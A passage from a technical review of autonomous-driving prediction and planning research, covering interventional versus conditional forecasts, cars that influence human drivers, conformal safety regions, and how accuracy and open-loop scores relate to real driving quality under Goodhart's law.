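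Nie and colleagues also varied the training objective. When they removed the penalties that protect normal driving, the score on hard scenes stayed about the same (80.20), but the score on random scenes with reacting traffic fell to 88.60, below the untrained planner's. When they minimised the expected loss over the attacks instead of giving extra weight to the worse one, the score on hard scenes was 76.80, also below the untrained planner's. The benefit therefore depended on how the researchers balanced preparing for bad cases against preserving ordinary skill, and they had to set that balance by hand.

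The method bases that balance on an estimate of how likely a second attacker is to make a scene harder, not on data about how often real drivers cut in or refuse to yield. The attackers use the same learned vocabulary of movements as the normal traffic, and the researchers penalise unrealistic behaviour. This keeps the attacks plausible, but the training won't include any kind of driver that the world model can't imitate. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the accuracy of the world model, doesn't cover all scenarios and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

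## Predictions that depend on the car's own plan: correlation taken for cause

When a car creeps into a junction to test whether an oncoming driver will yield, its planner needs a prediction of how that driver will respond to the creeping. A model that uses only the past can't provide this, so researchers have built prediction models that also take the car's plan as an input. They train these models on recorded traffic, so the planner may make an intervention error by treating a correlation in the recordings as an effect of its own action.

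### Asking what the other driver would do

Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, put the planner's question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" The team, from the self-driving company Waymo and the University of Pennsylvania, trained a neural network to answer it. The network receives the scene x, which includes the road and everyone's recent movements, and a future path s_A for vehicle A. It returns a probability distribution over the future paths of another vehicle B:

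p(s_B | s_A, x)

Each recorded scene has only one future, so the researchers had no alternative plans to train on. They picked a vehicle at random in each scene, entered the path it took as its plan, and trained the network to assign high probability to what the other vehicles did. In 5 per cent of cases they left the plan out, so the same network also learned to forecast without one. The recordings totalled 18 years of continuous driving.

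Knowing the plan made the forecasts more accurate. Weighting the six most likely forecasts by their probabilities, the average distance between forecast and real positions fell by 10 per cent, from 3.49 to 3.14. The error of the best of the six fell by 3 per cent, and by about 1 per cent on the public Argoverse dataset. These averages cover millions of pairs of vehicles, most of which hardly affect each other. In one scene where two vehicles did interact, the ordinary forecast had a car crossing the junction, while the conditional forecast correctly had it yielding to a turning car.

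Tolstaya and colleagues also score how strongly two vehicles, A and B, interact by measuring how much the forecast for B changes when the network is given A's path. Averaged over A's possible paths, this change is the mutual information between the two futures. Mutual information is symmetric, so the score is the same whether A influences B, B influences A, or both respond to something else. In their example of the last case, two cars side by side slow down because a traffic light changes. The model forecasts one car's braking from the other's, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't distinguish correlation from causation. They suggest first checking how likely the plan is under an ordinary forecast. That would catch unusual plans, but not a common plan that people carry out only in favourable circumstances.

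### A hundred approaches to a junction

Suppose that an engineer has recorded 100 occasions on which a driver waited to turn across the path of an oncoming car:

| | Other car yielded | Other car did not yield | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver entered | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Driver waited | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Of the 40 drivers who entered, 38 met a car that yielded. A conditional model trained on these recordings therefore gives a 95 per cent chance that the other car will yield if the planner's car enters. Let a successful pass be worth +1, a crash −10 and waiting 0, and assume that entering leads to a crash whenever the other car doesn't yield. The planner then expects

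0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = +0.45

and enters. But suppose that the recorded drivers entered because they had seen the other car slow down, and that entering has no effect on what the other car does. If the planner's car enters regardless, the other car yields half the time, and the average return is

0.50 × 1 − 0.50 × 10 = −4.5

The 95 per cent figure is accurate for the 40 drivers who chose to enter, but it is wrong when the planner uses it to evaluate entering regardless of what the other car is doing. Unlike the optimistic joint planner, this planner correctly averages over the other driver's responses, but it uses the wrong probabilities.

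The same table also fits the opposite explanation. Perhaps the recorded drivers entered at random, 20 per cent of oncoming drivers yield to a waiting car, and most of the rest yield when a car pulls out. Entering would then raise the chance of yielding from 20 to 95 per cent, and the planner would get the +0.45 it predicts. A planner built to treat the car as having no influence would make it wait unnecessarily. The table alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

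Entering is worthwhile only if the other car yields more than 10 times in 11, or about 91 per cent of the time. If half of all drivers would yield anyway, pulling out must cause at least 82 per cent of the rest to yield.

### Seeing and doing

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) makes this objection to conditional models in general. A conditional forecast describes how a driver behaves given the car's whole observed path. In effect, it treats him as though he knew the plan in advance, when a real driver learns it only as the car carries it out.

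In the theory of causality, p(h | r) is the probability of the human's path h after one observes the robot car's path r. The probability of h when one makes the car follow r, whatever happens around it, is p(h | do(r)). If the recorded drivers responded only to earlier moves that the data include, the two are related by

p(h | r) = p(h | do(r)) × Π_t p(r_t | earlier moves) / p(r)

The product, taken over the time steps, is the probability that a recorded driver would have made the moves in r if the other car had behaved as in h. Conditioning on the plan therefore gives more weight to the responses that would have led a human to choose it. In the junction example, drivers entered in 38 of the 50 cases where the other car yielded (76 per cent), compared with 40 per cent of all cases. The formula therefore gives a probability of 0.50 × 0.76/0.40 = 0.95 that the other car yields if the driver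 enters.

Tang and colleagues demonstrate the difference with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car travels at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5. In the "recorded" traffic, both follow the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers speed up and brake, with random variation added. The car that would arrive later, here the robot, normally gives way. They then have the robot accelerate hard to 10 metres per second and compare the conditional forecast with 10,000 simulations of what actually happens.

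According to the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. In the simulations, the human sometimes did not yield, and when he did, he began to brake much later than forecast. In the recorded traffic, a slower car rarely accelerates as the robot did unless the other car has already slowed down, so the conditional model treats the robot's acceleration as evidence that the human braked early, though he had not.

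### Testing a prediction model for foresight

Engineers can't repeat this comparison with real traffic because nobody knows the true formula for the drivers' behaviour. Tang and colleagues use the order of events instead. The car's actions five seconds from now can't affect what another driver does in the next two seconds, so giving the model the later part of the plan should not improve its forecast for those two seconds.

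Researchers tested Trajectron++, an established prediction model, on nuScenes, a dataset of real driving. They divided the car's six-second path into three equal segments and calculated each segment's Shapley value, which is how much the segment improved the forecast for the first two seconds, averaged over the possible combinations of the other segments. For the position at two seconds, the values were 0.033, 0.012 and 0.011. About 40 per cent of the benefit thus came from the last two segments, which the other drivers could not yet have seen.

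The leak came from a summary of the car's entire plan, which Trajectron++ uses to predict what the other driver intends. The model also takes in the plan one step at a time, but that input is harmless. When the researchers removed the summary, the contributions of the two later segments fell to zero.

The usual accuracy scores would not have exposed the fault. Compared with a model that received no plan, the original improved the likelihood it gave to the recorded paths by 13.4 per cent on the researchers' measure, and the corrected version by 4.8 per cent. The two versions' predictions were about equally far from the real final position. Information about the later plan helps to predict recordings, so ranking models by likelihood would favour the one with the leak.

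The study didn't connect either version to a planner, so the harm on real roads remains unmeasured. Tang and colleagues regard their test as a minimum requirement, because a planner may request forecasts for plans unlike any in the data. They recommend a separate detector for such plans, to stop the planner from exploiting those forecasts.

The correct order of events doesn't remove every false cause either. In the traffic-light example, suppose a model simulates both cars step by step but doesn't simulate the light. It has learned that when one car brakes, its neighbour usually brakes a moment later. If the planner's car brakes for some other reason, the model will still forecast that the neighbour brakes. The model passes the Shapley test, since it uses only earlier moves, but it treats the effect of a shared cause, the light, as one car's influence on the other. A wave or glance between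 drivers that the sensors missed would cause the same error.

### Cars that set out to influence drivers

A planner that ignores its influence on people also makes mistakes. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argue that cars which only predict other drivers and stay out of their way become defensive and hard for others to understand. Their car instead chooses its actions partly for their effect on a human driver.

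The planner represents the driver as someone with a reward function of his own, R_H. The researchers obtained this function through inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from observed behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. Given the current state x and the car's planned actions u_R, the modelled driver chooses

u*_H(x, u_R) = the actions u_H that maximise R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

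and the car chooses the u_R that maximises its own reward R_R(x, u_R, u*_H(x, u_R)). *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of this work, describes it as a game in which the car leads and the human follows.

In this model, the car's action causes the driver's response. He brakes to avoid hitting a car that has cut in, regardless of which actions usually occurred together in the recordings. Optimisation then produced behaviour that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a human to make him slow down, blocked two lanes to get him to move into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that he would go first. A planner that treated the human as a moving obstacle merged behind him. Sadigh and colleagues' user study suggests that the car can change people's driving in these ways.

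The plans depend on R_H being accurate. Sadigh and colleagues allow for imperfect drivers by making the probability of each response proportional to exp(R_H). Suppose a driver can brake for the merging car or carry on, and R_H makes braking worth 3 points more to him. The predicted probability that he brakes is then e³/(1 + e³), or 95 per cent, and with the payoffs from the junction example the planner calculates an expected value of +0.48 for merging. If he is in a hurry and braking is really worth only 1 point more, the probability is 73 per cent and the same merge is worth −1.96. The planner is right that merging makes him more likely to brake, but it overestimates the effect enough to choose a bad plan. Merging is worthwhile only if braking is worth at least 2.3 points more to the driver than carrying on.

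The equation for u*_H also has the modelled driver respond to the car's whole sequence of actions, so he has the same foresight that Tang and colleagues found in conditional forecasts. But frequent replanning gives the car a chance to correct itself if the real driver doesn't brake. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, in *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, raise the more general problem of how well the driver models in such controllers predict real people.

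*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) observes that cars are starting to become more aggressive as planners adopt game theory, and proposes planning with courtesy towards the human. Courtesy changes the planner's reward function so that the car is less willing to impose on other drivers, but it doesn't correct a false prediction that they will brake.

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version of the method that deals with the forecast directly. The car estimates each driver's style or attention from his behaviour instead of assuming that everyone has the same reward function. It also takes some actions partly to learn more, such as inching forward at a junction to see whether it can go through. This worked significantly better than passive observation. If the car's decision to inch forward doesn't depend on a sign that the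 driver was about to yield anyway, his reaction is evidence of how inching forward affects him, which the table of 100 approaches could not provide. The car can still stop if he keeps coming.

### Two recent planners

*INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, September 2026) describes a planner that meets the objection about foresight. The planner first selects five different manoeuvres, such as an early or late lane change. For each one, a learned traffic model called SMART simulates all the vehicles in half-second steps. After each step, the planner replaces the movement that SMART generated for the planner's own car with the one from the manoeuvre. The other vehicles then respond to what has happened so far, without access to the rest of the plan.

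Distelzweig and colleagues call this exact conditioning on the manoeuvre, but in Tang and colleagues' terms it is an intervention, because overwriting the car's moves removes the factors p(r_t | earlier moves) from the formula. Tang and colleagues had suggested using a joint traffic model this way as one way to meet their objection. But SMART learned its responses from recordings, so the effect of a cause missing from the data can still be mistaken for the car's influence.

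The planner next improves each manoeuvre with the cross-entropy method, comparing 24 variants in each of 10 rounds. It doesn't request new forecasts from SMART during this search, since that would take up to 1,200 queries instead of 5. The researchers assume that drivers respond to the general intention behind a manoeuvre rather than its exact path. To keep this assumption plausible, they subtract a penalty from a variant's score for each metre it departs from the original.

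Removing the penalty lets the search exploit the fixed forecast. On hard scenes from the nuPlan benchmark, the car's progress score rose by 4.0 points, but its score for keeping a safe time gap before a possible collision fell by 6.3. On 30 lane changes from InterPlan, the safety score fell by 6.7. The moderate penalty gave the highest overall score on both tests. A penalty five times as strong reduced progress without making the car safer. These results are close to the pattern that Goodhart's law describes. Even the standard settings drop the penalty for any manoeuvre that leads to a collision in the forecast. The search can then move far from the original manoeuvre while the other drivers in the forecast still react to the original.

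Letting the forecast depend on the car's plan helped only where interaction mattered. On the hard nuPlan scenes, a forecast from the same model that did not depend on the plan scored 0.14 points higher. On the lane changes, it scored 4.36 points lower because the car made less progress, while safety was the same. The surrounding traffic in both tests followed the intelligent driver model, so the results depend on how that formula responds to a merging car.

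Three of the same researchers had worked on a different approach in December 2025. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, present Bayesian iterative best response, or BIBeR. It begins with a forecast that ignores the car's plan and gives five possible paths for each surrounding vehicle. The planner's own car has 128 candidate paths. All the vehicles, starting with the planner's, then take turns to reweight their paths according to

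new weight = old weight × exp(c·R)

R is the path's reward, which increases with progress and comfort and decreases if the path conflicts with the other vehicles' currently favoured paths. After ten rounds, the result approximates a Nash equilibrium, in which no vehicle can increase its reward by changing only its own path.

This game predicts the response to the car's plan, so a correlation between plans and responses in the recordings can't distort the prediction. As in the work of Sadigh and colleagues, the prediction instead depends on the assumed rewards being right. A driver who cares less about a near miss than R implies will not make room as the game predicts.

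BIBeR uses the number c to guard against this. After each observation, it compares how well the game's forecast and the original forecast fit what the driver did, and updates c by Bayes' rule. If c starts at 0.5 and the driver's position is four times as likely under the original forecast, c falls to 0.2. A second such observation lowers it to 0.06. With c near zero, the rewards hardly change the weights, and the planner returns to the original forecast. This improved the safety margin in simulation, most of all in lane changes. But BIBeR can correct a wrong forecast only after the driver has shown how he behaves, and his behaviour while the car waits may reveal little about what he will do once it pulls out.

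The benefit of modelling reactions depended heavily on the simulated traffic. SPDM, the planner that supplies BIBeR's candidate paths, assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed. The scores below are out of 100:

| Test | Surrounding traffic | SPDM | BIBeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterPlan lane changes | Intelligent driver model | 84.07 | 81.17 |
| InterPlan lane changes | SMART | 63.40 | 70.03 |
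| nuPlan, random scenes | Intelligent driver model | 92.54 | 90.92 |
| nuPlan, random scenes | SMART | 89.50 | 86.50 |

In lane changes, BIBeR did worse than the simpler planner when the other vehicles followed the formula and better when they followed the learned model, SMART. Distelzweig and colleagues consider SMART the more realistic of the two, and say that simulated traffic covers only some of the ways people behave. But SMART learned from recordings, so it too may treat correlation as influence.

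*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, September 2026), a perspective article without experiments, distinguishes prediction from causation. A model that takes an action as input estimates what may follow it. To claim that the action would cause the outcome, an engineer needs further assumptions, because recordings contain results only for the actions that people took. Ma and colleagues want engineers to state these assumptions, and name interactive simulation, controlled experiments and natural experiments as possible support. They also want a car with too little evidence to gather more or wait where that is feasible. Their proposal describes the evidence needed before a planner relies on its influence, but doesn't explain how to obtain it for a stranger at a junction.

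### Safety regions that depend on the old plan

Some planners surround each forecast with a safety region and keep the car outside it. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing the size of such a region without assuming that the forecast is good. An engineer takes n recorded encounters that played no part in training and measures the largest forecast error in each. For a permitted miss rate α, the radius q is the k-th smallest of these errors, where

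k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 encounters and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest error, say 2 metres. If a new encounter comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than q. A poor forecast makes the region larger, but the guarantee still holds.

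The guarantee requires the new encounter to be exchangeable with the old ones, which means their order carries no information. A change of plan can break this condition. Suppose the engineer recorded the 99 encounters with a cautious car that always waited, so oncoming drivers held their speed. With a region of only 2 metres, the planner finds room to turn in some encounters. Drivers now brake or swerve, which they had no reason to do before, so the old errors don't show how far these drivers will end up from the forecast.

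Suppose the car enters in 30 per cent of encounters, and the region contains the driver's path in only 60 per cent of those but in 95 per cent of the rest. Overall coverage is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 84.5 per cent, and the whole shortfall occurs in the encounters where the car relies on the region most. Even without any change in behaviour, the promised 95 per cent is an average over all encounters, so the permitted misses could all occur in the 30 per cent in which the car enters. The miss rate in those encounters would then be about 17 per cent.

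An engineer can recalibrate by running the new planner and measuring the errors again. This restores the guarantee for that planner, but not for its first encounters with people. The new radius may also lead to a different plan, which changes people's behaviour again, and the process may never settle.

Another repair widens the region before the new plan goes into use. Suppose the forecast stays the same, the new plan never departs from the old by more than d metres, and each driver's path shifts by at most β metres for every metre of change in the plan. No error can then grow by more than βd, so widening the radius from q to q + βd keeps the 95 per cent guarantee. With q = 2, d = 3 and β = 0.5, the new radius is 3.5 metres. The method suits gradual changes of plan. At a junction, a small change can decide whether a driver stops or carries on, which moves his later position by tens of metres.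 The region may then become so large that the car never turns. Estimating β also requires knowing how drivers respond to the car, and correlations in recorded driving can give a false value because they may not reflect that response.

The planner can instead adjust the radius as it drives, adding η(1 − α) after a miss and subtracting ηα after a success. With η = 0.5 metres and α = 0.05, a miss adds 47.5 centimetres to the radius and a success subtracts 2.5, so nineteen successes cancel one miss. As long as the errors have some upper limit, the long-run miss rate approaches 5 per cent however people respond. This guarantee applies to the average over many forecasts, not to the next turn, and the planner widens its region only after a miss, which may be a collision.

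Ma and colleagues point out that better calibration can't recover a hazard that the model doesn't represent. If every recorded driver had already slowed before anyone pulled out in front of him, the prediction errors contain no example of a driver surprised by a car that pulls out whether or not he has slowed.

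## Choosing a prediction model by its accuracy score

Developers usually choose a planner's prediction model by running several models on recorded traffic and picking the one whose forecasts come closest to what the drivers did. This accuracy score is another proxy, because the developers' goal is a car that drives well. Public leaderboards, which rank models by accuracy, add to the pressure to optimize the score.

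### What displacement error measures

The usual score is displacement error, the distance between where the model expected a vehicle to be and where it really went. If p_t is the real position t steps ahead and p̂_t is the forecast, the average displacement error over T steps is

ADE = (1/T) Σ_{t=1..T} ‖p̂_t − p_t‖

The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the predicted and actual positions at the last step. Many models give several forecasts for each vehicle, usually six, and the scores minADE and minFDE use only the closest one.

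None of these scores takes account of what the planner's own car is trying to do. Suppose a car needs four seconds to turn left across the oncoming lane. An oncoming car is 30 metres away and travels at 10 metres per second, so it arrives in three seconds. Another car has already passed the junction and is driving away at the same speed. Three models each get one of these speeds wrong by 3 metres per second:

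| Model | Mistake | ADE over both cars | Forecast arrival of the oncoming car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Departing car at 7 m/s | 3.75 m | 3.0 s | Waits |
| B | Oncoming car at 7 m/s | 3.75 m | 4.3 s | Turns into its path |
| C | Oncoming car at 13 m/s | 3.75 m | 2.3 s | Waits |

In each case, the model predicts one car's position exactly and misjudges the other's by 3, 6, 9 and 12 metres after one, two, three and four seconds. The misjudged car's average error is 7.5 metres each time, but only model B's error is dangerous.

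A model can get a perfect minADE score even when its most probable forecast is wrong, because minADE counts only the forecast closest to what happened. Suppose five of a model's six forecasts show an oncoming driver braking and the sixth shows him holding his speed. If he holds his speed, the model gets a perfect score, but a planner that uses only the most probable forecast may still turn in front of him.

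### Accurate forecasts and good driving

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested ten prediction models, from a constant-speed rule to large neural networks, with two planners in SUMMIT, a simulator in which other road users react to the car. One planner treats each forecast as certain, while the other allows for uncertainty and interaction. The researchers trained models on recordings from the same simulator so that the recordings and the test had the same kind of drivers. They judged the driving by average speed, smoothness and the share of time the car spent within a metre of another road user.

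Prediction accuracy on the recordings did not correlate strongly with driving performance, but accuracy measured while the car was driving did. Tran and colleagues attribute this to a "dynamics gap". The car brakes or advances according to its forecasts and other drivers respond, so the choice of prediction model affects which traffic situations arise. The recordings contain only situations that arose from someone else's driving.

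The researchers could slow the simulation to a tenth of real speed, which gave slow models ten times as long to produce a forecast. When the planner had to work in real time, driving performance depended on the balance between the prediction model's accuracy and its computing speed.

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested prediction models in 50 interactive scenes from nuPlan, each 15 seconds long. The other road users replayed a recording, which removed their reactions from the comparison. One planner used only the most probable forecast for each vehicle, while the other, a contingency planner, prepared branches for several forecasts. The "mini" models are versions of the published ones with 50 to 86 per cent fewer parameters. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the figures in brackets are the share of scenes in which the car was at fault for a collision.

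| Prediction model | minADE on recordings | Single-forecast planner | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 m | 0.746 (12%) | 0.881 (2%) |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 (14%) | 0.837 (6%) |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 m | 0.693 (10%) | 0.836 (4%) |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 (12%) | 0.818 (8%) |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.697 (16%) | 0.850 (2%) |
| Autobot | 0.60 m | 0.585 (14%) | 0.790 (8%) |
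| Autobot-Mini | 1.20 m | 0.580 (14%) | 0.805 (4%) |
| Simple motion rules | 2.23 to 3.89 m | 0.697 (18%) | 0.748 (4%) |

With the single-forecast planner, simple rules such as constant speed did as well as the best learned model. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that stable forecasts matter more for this planner than accurate ones. Autobot's forecasts changed most from one moment to the next, and the planner kept changing its plan with them.

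The contingency planner scored worst with the least accurate forecasts and best with perfect ones. Among the learned models in between, accuracy was a poor guide to the planner's score, and MTR-Mini, one of the less accurate, gave the highest. But the gap between MTR and MTR-Mini was only three collisions in 50 scenes. The paper's claim that MTR-Mini consistently outperforms the full model does not hold for the single-forecast planner, which scored the same with both models and collided more often with MTR-Mini.

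Changing the planner made more difference than changing the learned model. Even with perfect forecasts, the single-forecast planner had an at-fault collision in 6 of the 50 scenes, compared with 1 for the contingency planner.

*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, ran three learned prediction models with one planner in 9,059 scenarios based on real driving. Lower ADE went with worse overall driving, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.40. These figures don't show that the more accurate of two models leads to worse driving, because the researchers appear to have calculated the correlations across scenarios for one model at a time. In slow, dense traffic, for example, positions are easy to forecast and the car makes little progress, which would produce such a correlation even if accuracy did no harm.

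Da and colleagues propose a score that changes with the situation:

score = P_c × spread − (1 − P_c) × ADE

P_c is the estimated probability that the scenario is critical, such as a busy junction. The spread measures how widely the model's forecasts differ. Models that cover many possible movements therefore score higher in critical scenarios, while more accurate models score higher elsewhere. The score's correlation with overall driving performance was only between 0.18 and 0.27 for the three models, so it accounts for at most 7 per cent of the variation. If developers competed on this score, they could raise it by scattering forecasts in all directions. The researchers suggest limiting the spread to the distance a vehicle could physically cover.

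### Scores for the car's own path

Many learned planners output a path for their own car without making a separate forecast. Developers can rate that path by its distance from the one the recorded human driver took. This rating gives clearer evidence of what happens when developers improve an open-loop score, although it doesn't measure how well the planner predicts other people.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan, all out of 100. The open-loop score rates a planner's eight-second path against the human driver's. The closed-loop scores rate 15 seconds of simulated driving for safety, progress and comfort.

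| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, traffic replays a recording | Closed loop, traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 82 | 57 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 76 | 45 | 44 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent driver model (formula) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 44 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules, learned correction) | 84 | 93 | 92 |

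PDM-Open, which had the best open-loop score, receives the centre line of its route and its own recent movements but no information about other vehicles. In closed loop its small errors build up until the car leaves the road. The driving formula, by contrast, may lose points in the open-loop test for taking a different lane from the human's, even if it drives safely in it.

The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so for PDM-Hybrid, Dauner and colleagues added to PDM-Closed a learned module that corrects only the later part. The open-loop score rose from 44 to 84, while the car drove exactly as before. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which ranked entries by the average of the three scores. PDM-Closed's scores in the table average only 76, well below the runner-up's 87 in the challenge, so the entry probably would not have won without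 the correction.

When the researchers let the module correct the first two seconds as well, the open-loop score rose another 3 points, to 87, but the closed-loop score with reacting traffic fell from 92 to 58.

Forecasts of other people's movements still had some value in these tests. PDM-Closed predicts that everyone will keep their present speed and direction, and its score fell from 92 to 86 without that forecast. The closed-loop score is also an imperfect measure of driving. PDM-Closed has an advantage because it ranks its plans with a function that closely resembles this score. Dauner and colleagues found the reacting traffic unrealistically passive and the replayed traffic, which does not react to the car, too aggressive.

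### Training a planner to raise its score

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) optimized a planner more strongly for an open-loop score and then measured how it drove. They took a released planner that plans from camera images and trained it to imitate a human's driving in a new city. They then used reinforcement learning to raise a score that covers collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort over each complete four-second path. The last column below shows how much the speed in the first part of the plan exceeded the car's current speed.

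| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Collisions | Speed offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 0.18 m/s |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 0.64 m/s |
| Imitation, then reward for the planned path | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 0.70 m/s |
| Imitation, then reward for the path driven | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | −0.07 m/s |

The same planner fell from 84.4 to 78.1 per cent after it learned to raise its score. The test had 90 four-second events, and the researchers chose half of them because the released planner failed on them in open loop. The fall amounts to about six more failures, averaged over three training runs.

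Other road users followed their recorded paths, so their reactions played no part. Zhu and colleagues blame the car's own speed. The car carries out only the first half-second of each plan before making a new one, so if each plan starts slightly too fast, the car gains speed every time it replans. The score is barely sensitive to this fault. When the researchers made the first segment of recorded human paths 1 metre per second faster, the score changed by less than 0.001 on average.

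However, the offset was nearly as large after imitation alone, so its rise from 0.64 to 0.70 may not explain the whole loss. Better evidence comes from changing what the score rated. When the researchers applied the score to the path that resulted from repeated replanning, success rose to 94.4 per cent. Success reached 95.2 per cent when they also rewarded the planner for keeping its initial speed changes close to a human's, as shown in the table's last row.

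The original reward's effect depended on the starting point and the data. Without the imitation stage, training with it cut the released planner's success from 82.2 to 62.6 per cent. On the public NAVSIM benchmark, the same kind of training raised success from 88.3 to 89.6 per cent.

The same research group looked for faults that such a score can't detect. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined NAVSIM's original driving score, which gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. They built 42 pairs of paths that were alike in the other scored respects, but one path in each pair went the wrong way for an average of 8.8 metres. The average score of the wrong-way paths differed from that of the other paths by only 0.00002.

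Planners trained on the score sometimes got worse at driving in the correct direction. Reinforcement learning raised the score of ReCogDrive-2B, a learned planner, from 0.863 to 0.905, but its rating for driving in the correct direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Both rose for another planner, NoRD. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar effect in TOAD, a planner that searches for paths with a high predicted score. As the search went on, its top-scoring path did better on the official score but complied less with the driving direction. The model's weights stayed fixed, so further training can't explain the change.

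### A poor measure or Goodhart's law?

An accuracy score can be a poor guide to driving quality even if nobody competes on it. If the two are only loosely related to begin with, choosing the most accurate model doesn't help much. Goodhart's law is the stronger claim that selecting for the score weakens the relation or makes the driving worse. Testing that claim requires comparing results at different amounts of selection.

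Tran and colleagues, Bouzidi and colleagues, and Da and colleagues each compared finished prediction models, so their results don't demonstrate Goodhart's law. They mostly show that displacement error was a coarse measure from the start. It can identify very bad forecasts, at least for a planner that makes good use of forecasts, but it can't reliably rank models whose errors differ by a few centimetres.

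Competition may have made those small differences even less informative. According to Bouzidi and colleagues, less than 15 centimetres separates the top 100 entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard. With so many close entries, part of the winner's lead is probably due to luck or to peculiarities of the benchmark, as in the optimiser's curse. In tests by Bouzidi's team, the full versions of MTR and Wayformer beat the smaller ones by 4 and 3 centimetres on data like their training data, but the lead disappeared on nuPlan, which none of the models had trained on. A developer who chose the larger model for its score on the familiar data would have gained nothing on the new data, which fits the weak form of Goodhart's law.

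The evidence for the strong form comes from planners that output their own path. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, training raised the score but made the driving worse, and so did the correction to the first two seconds of PDM-Hybrid's plans. In both cases, the worse driving involves errors that build up as the car replans. The score used for selection rated each plan separately, so selecting by it did nothing to remove those errors. No study covered here trained a series of models to predict other people with steadily lower displacement error and found that driving first improved and then got worse.

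### Finding the mispredictions that mattered

A developer who wants a better measure can ask what each misprediction cost. In *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy do this by calculating regret from recordings of the robot's own drives:

1. Let the robot drive, and record its actions and everyone else's.
2. Return to each moment at which it chose a plan, and replace the forecast with what the people really did.
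3. Score all the candidate plans again against those real actions.
4. Subtract the score of the plan the robot carried out from the highest score.

With h for the people's real actions, a for a candidate plan, â for the plan carried out and R for the reward, the result is

regret = max over a of R(a, h) − R(â, h)

If the forecast was wrong but the robot still chose the best plan, its regret is zero.

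Rewards in different situations may not be comparable. In one simulated scene, the robot expected a stopped truck to drive off, changed lanes and collided. In another, it swerved sharply at a junction to avoid traffic. The regrets were 11.4 and 11.7, as if the swerve were slightly worse. The researchers therefore convert rewards into probabilities:

P(a | h) = exp(R(a, h)) / Σ exp(R(a′, h))

where the sum covers all candidate plans a′. Regret is now the probability of the best plan minus that of the plan carried out. It lies between 0 and 1, and came to 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve. A planner without a reward function can use the probabilities that it assigns to its own paths instead.

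In the two pedestrian runs described earlier, this regret was 0.307 for the harmful misprediction and 0.053 for the harmless one. It was 0.078 in a run with a correct prediction.

The probabilistic form has its own weakness because its value depends on how many good plans there were. Suppose the robot's choice was worth 10 points less than the best plan. If the best plan was the only alternative, the regret is almost 1. If there were ten equally good best plans, each has a probability of about 0.1, so the regret is only about 0.1, even though the robot still lost 10 points and the mistake was easier to avoid.

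The researchers applied the metric to 96 simulated drives of 20 seconds and picked out the 20 with the highest regret. Only seven of these were also among the 20 with the highest ADE. In one drive with a high ADE, most of the error came from the model repeatedly predicting that a distant vehicle would change lanes. Converting regret to probabilities changed only one of the 20 selections.

### Regret in hindsight and regret in a bound

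The regret bound for a self-driving car beside one human driver uses assumed error sizes to set an upper limit on average regret in advance, while the metric gives a number for each recorded drive afterwards. The bound is relative to the best possible policy, but the metric compares the robot's choice only with the candidate plans it scores.

Like the bound, the metric holds people's actions fixed, so it can't measure how they would have responded to plans the car didn't carry out.

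Hindsight can also make a sound decision look bad. If only one driver in twenty yields, the car is right to wait, but its decision will have some regret whenever a driver does yield. Developers can use high regret to find where a better forecast would have helped, even if no model could have provided it.

### Retraining on high-regret drives

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy then tested whether these drives were especially useful for training. They held back 20 drives and retrained the prediction model on different selections from the other 76. The table gives results for the three high-regret drives among those 20. Collision cost and regret are averages over three training runs, and ADE comes from the best run.

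| Drives used for retraining | Collision cost | Regret | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.83 | 0.034 | 0.639 m |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.49 | 0.019 | 0.386 m |
| 20 at random | 7.21 | 0.016 | 0.366 m |
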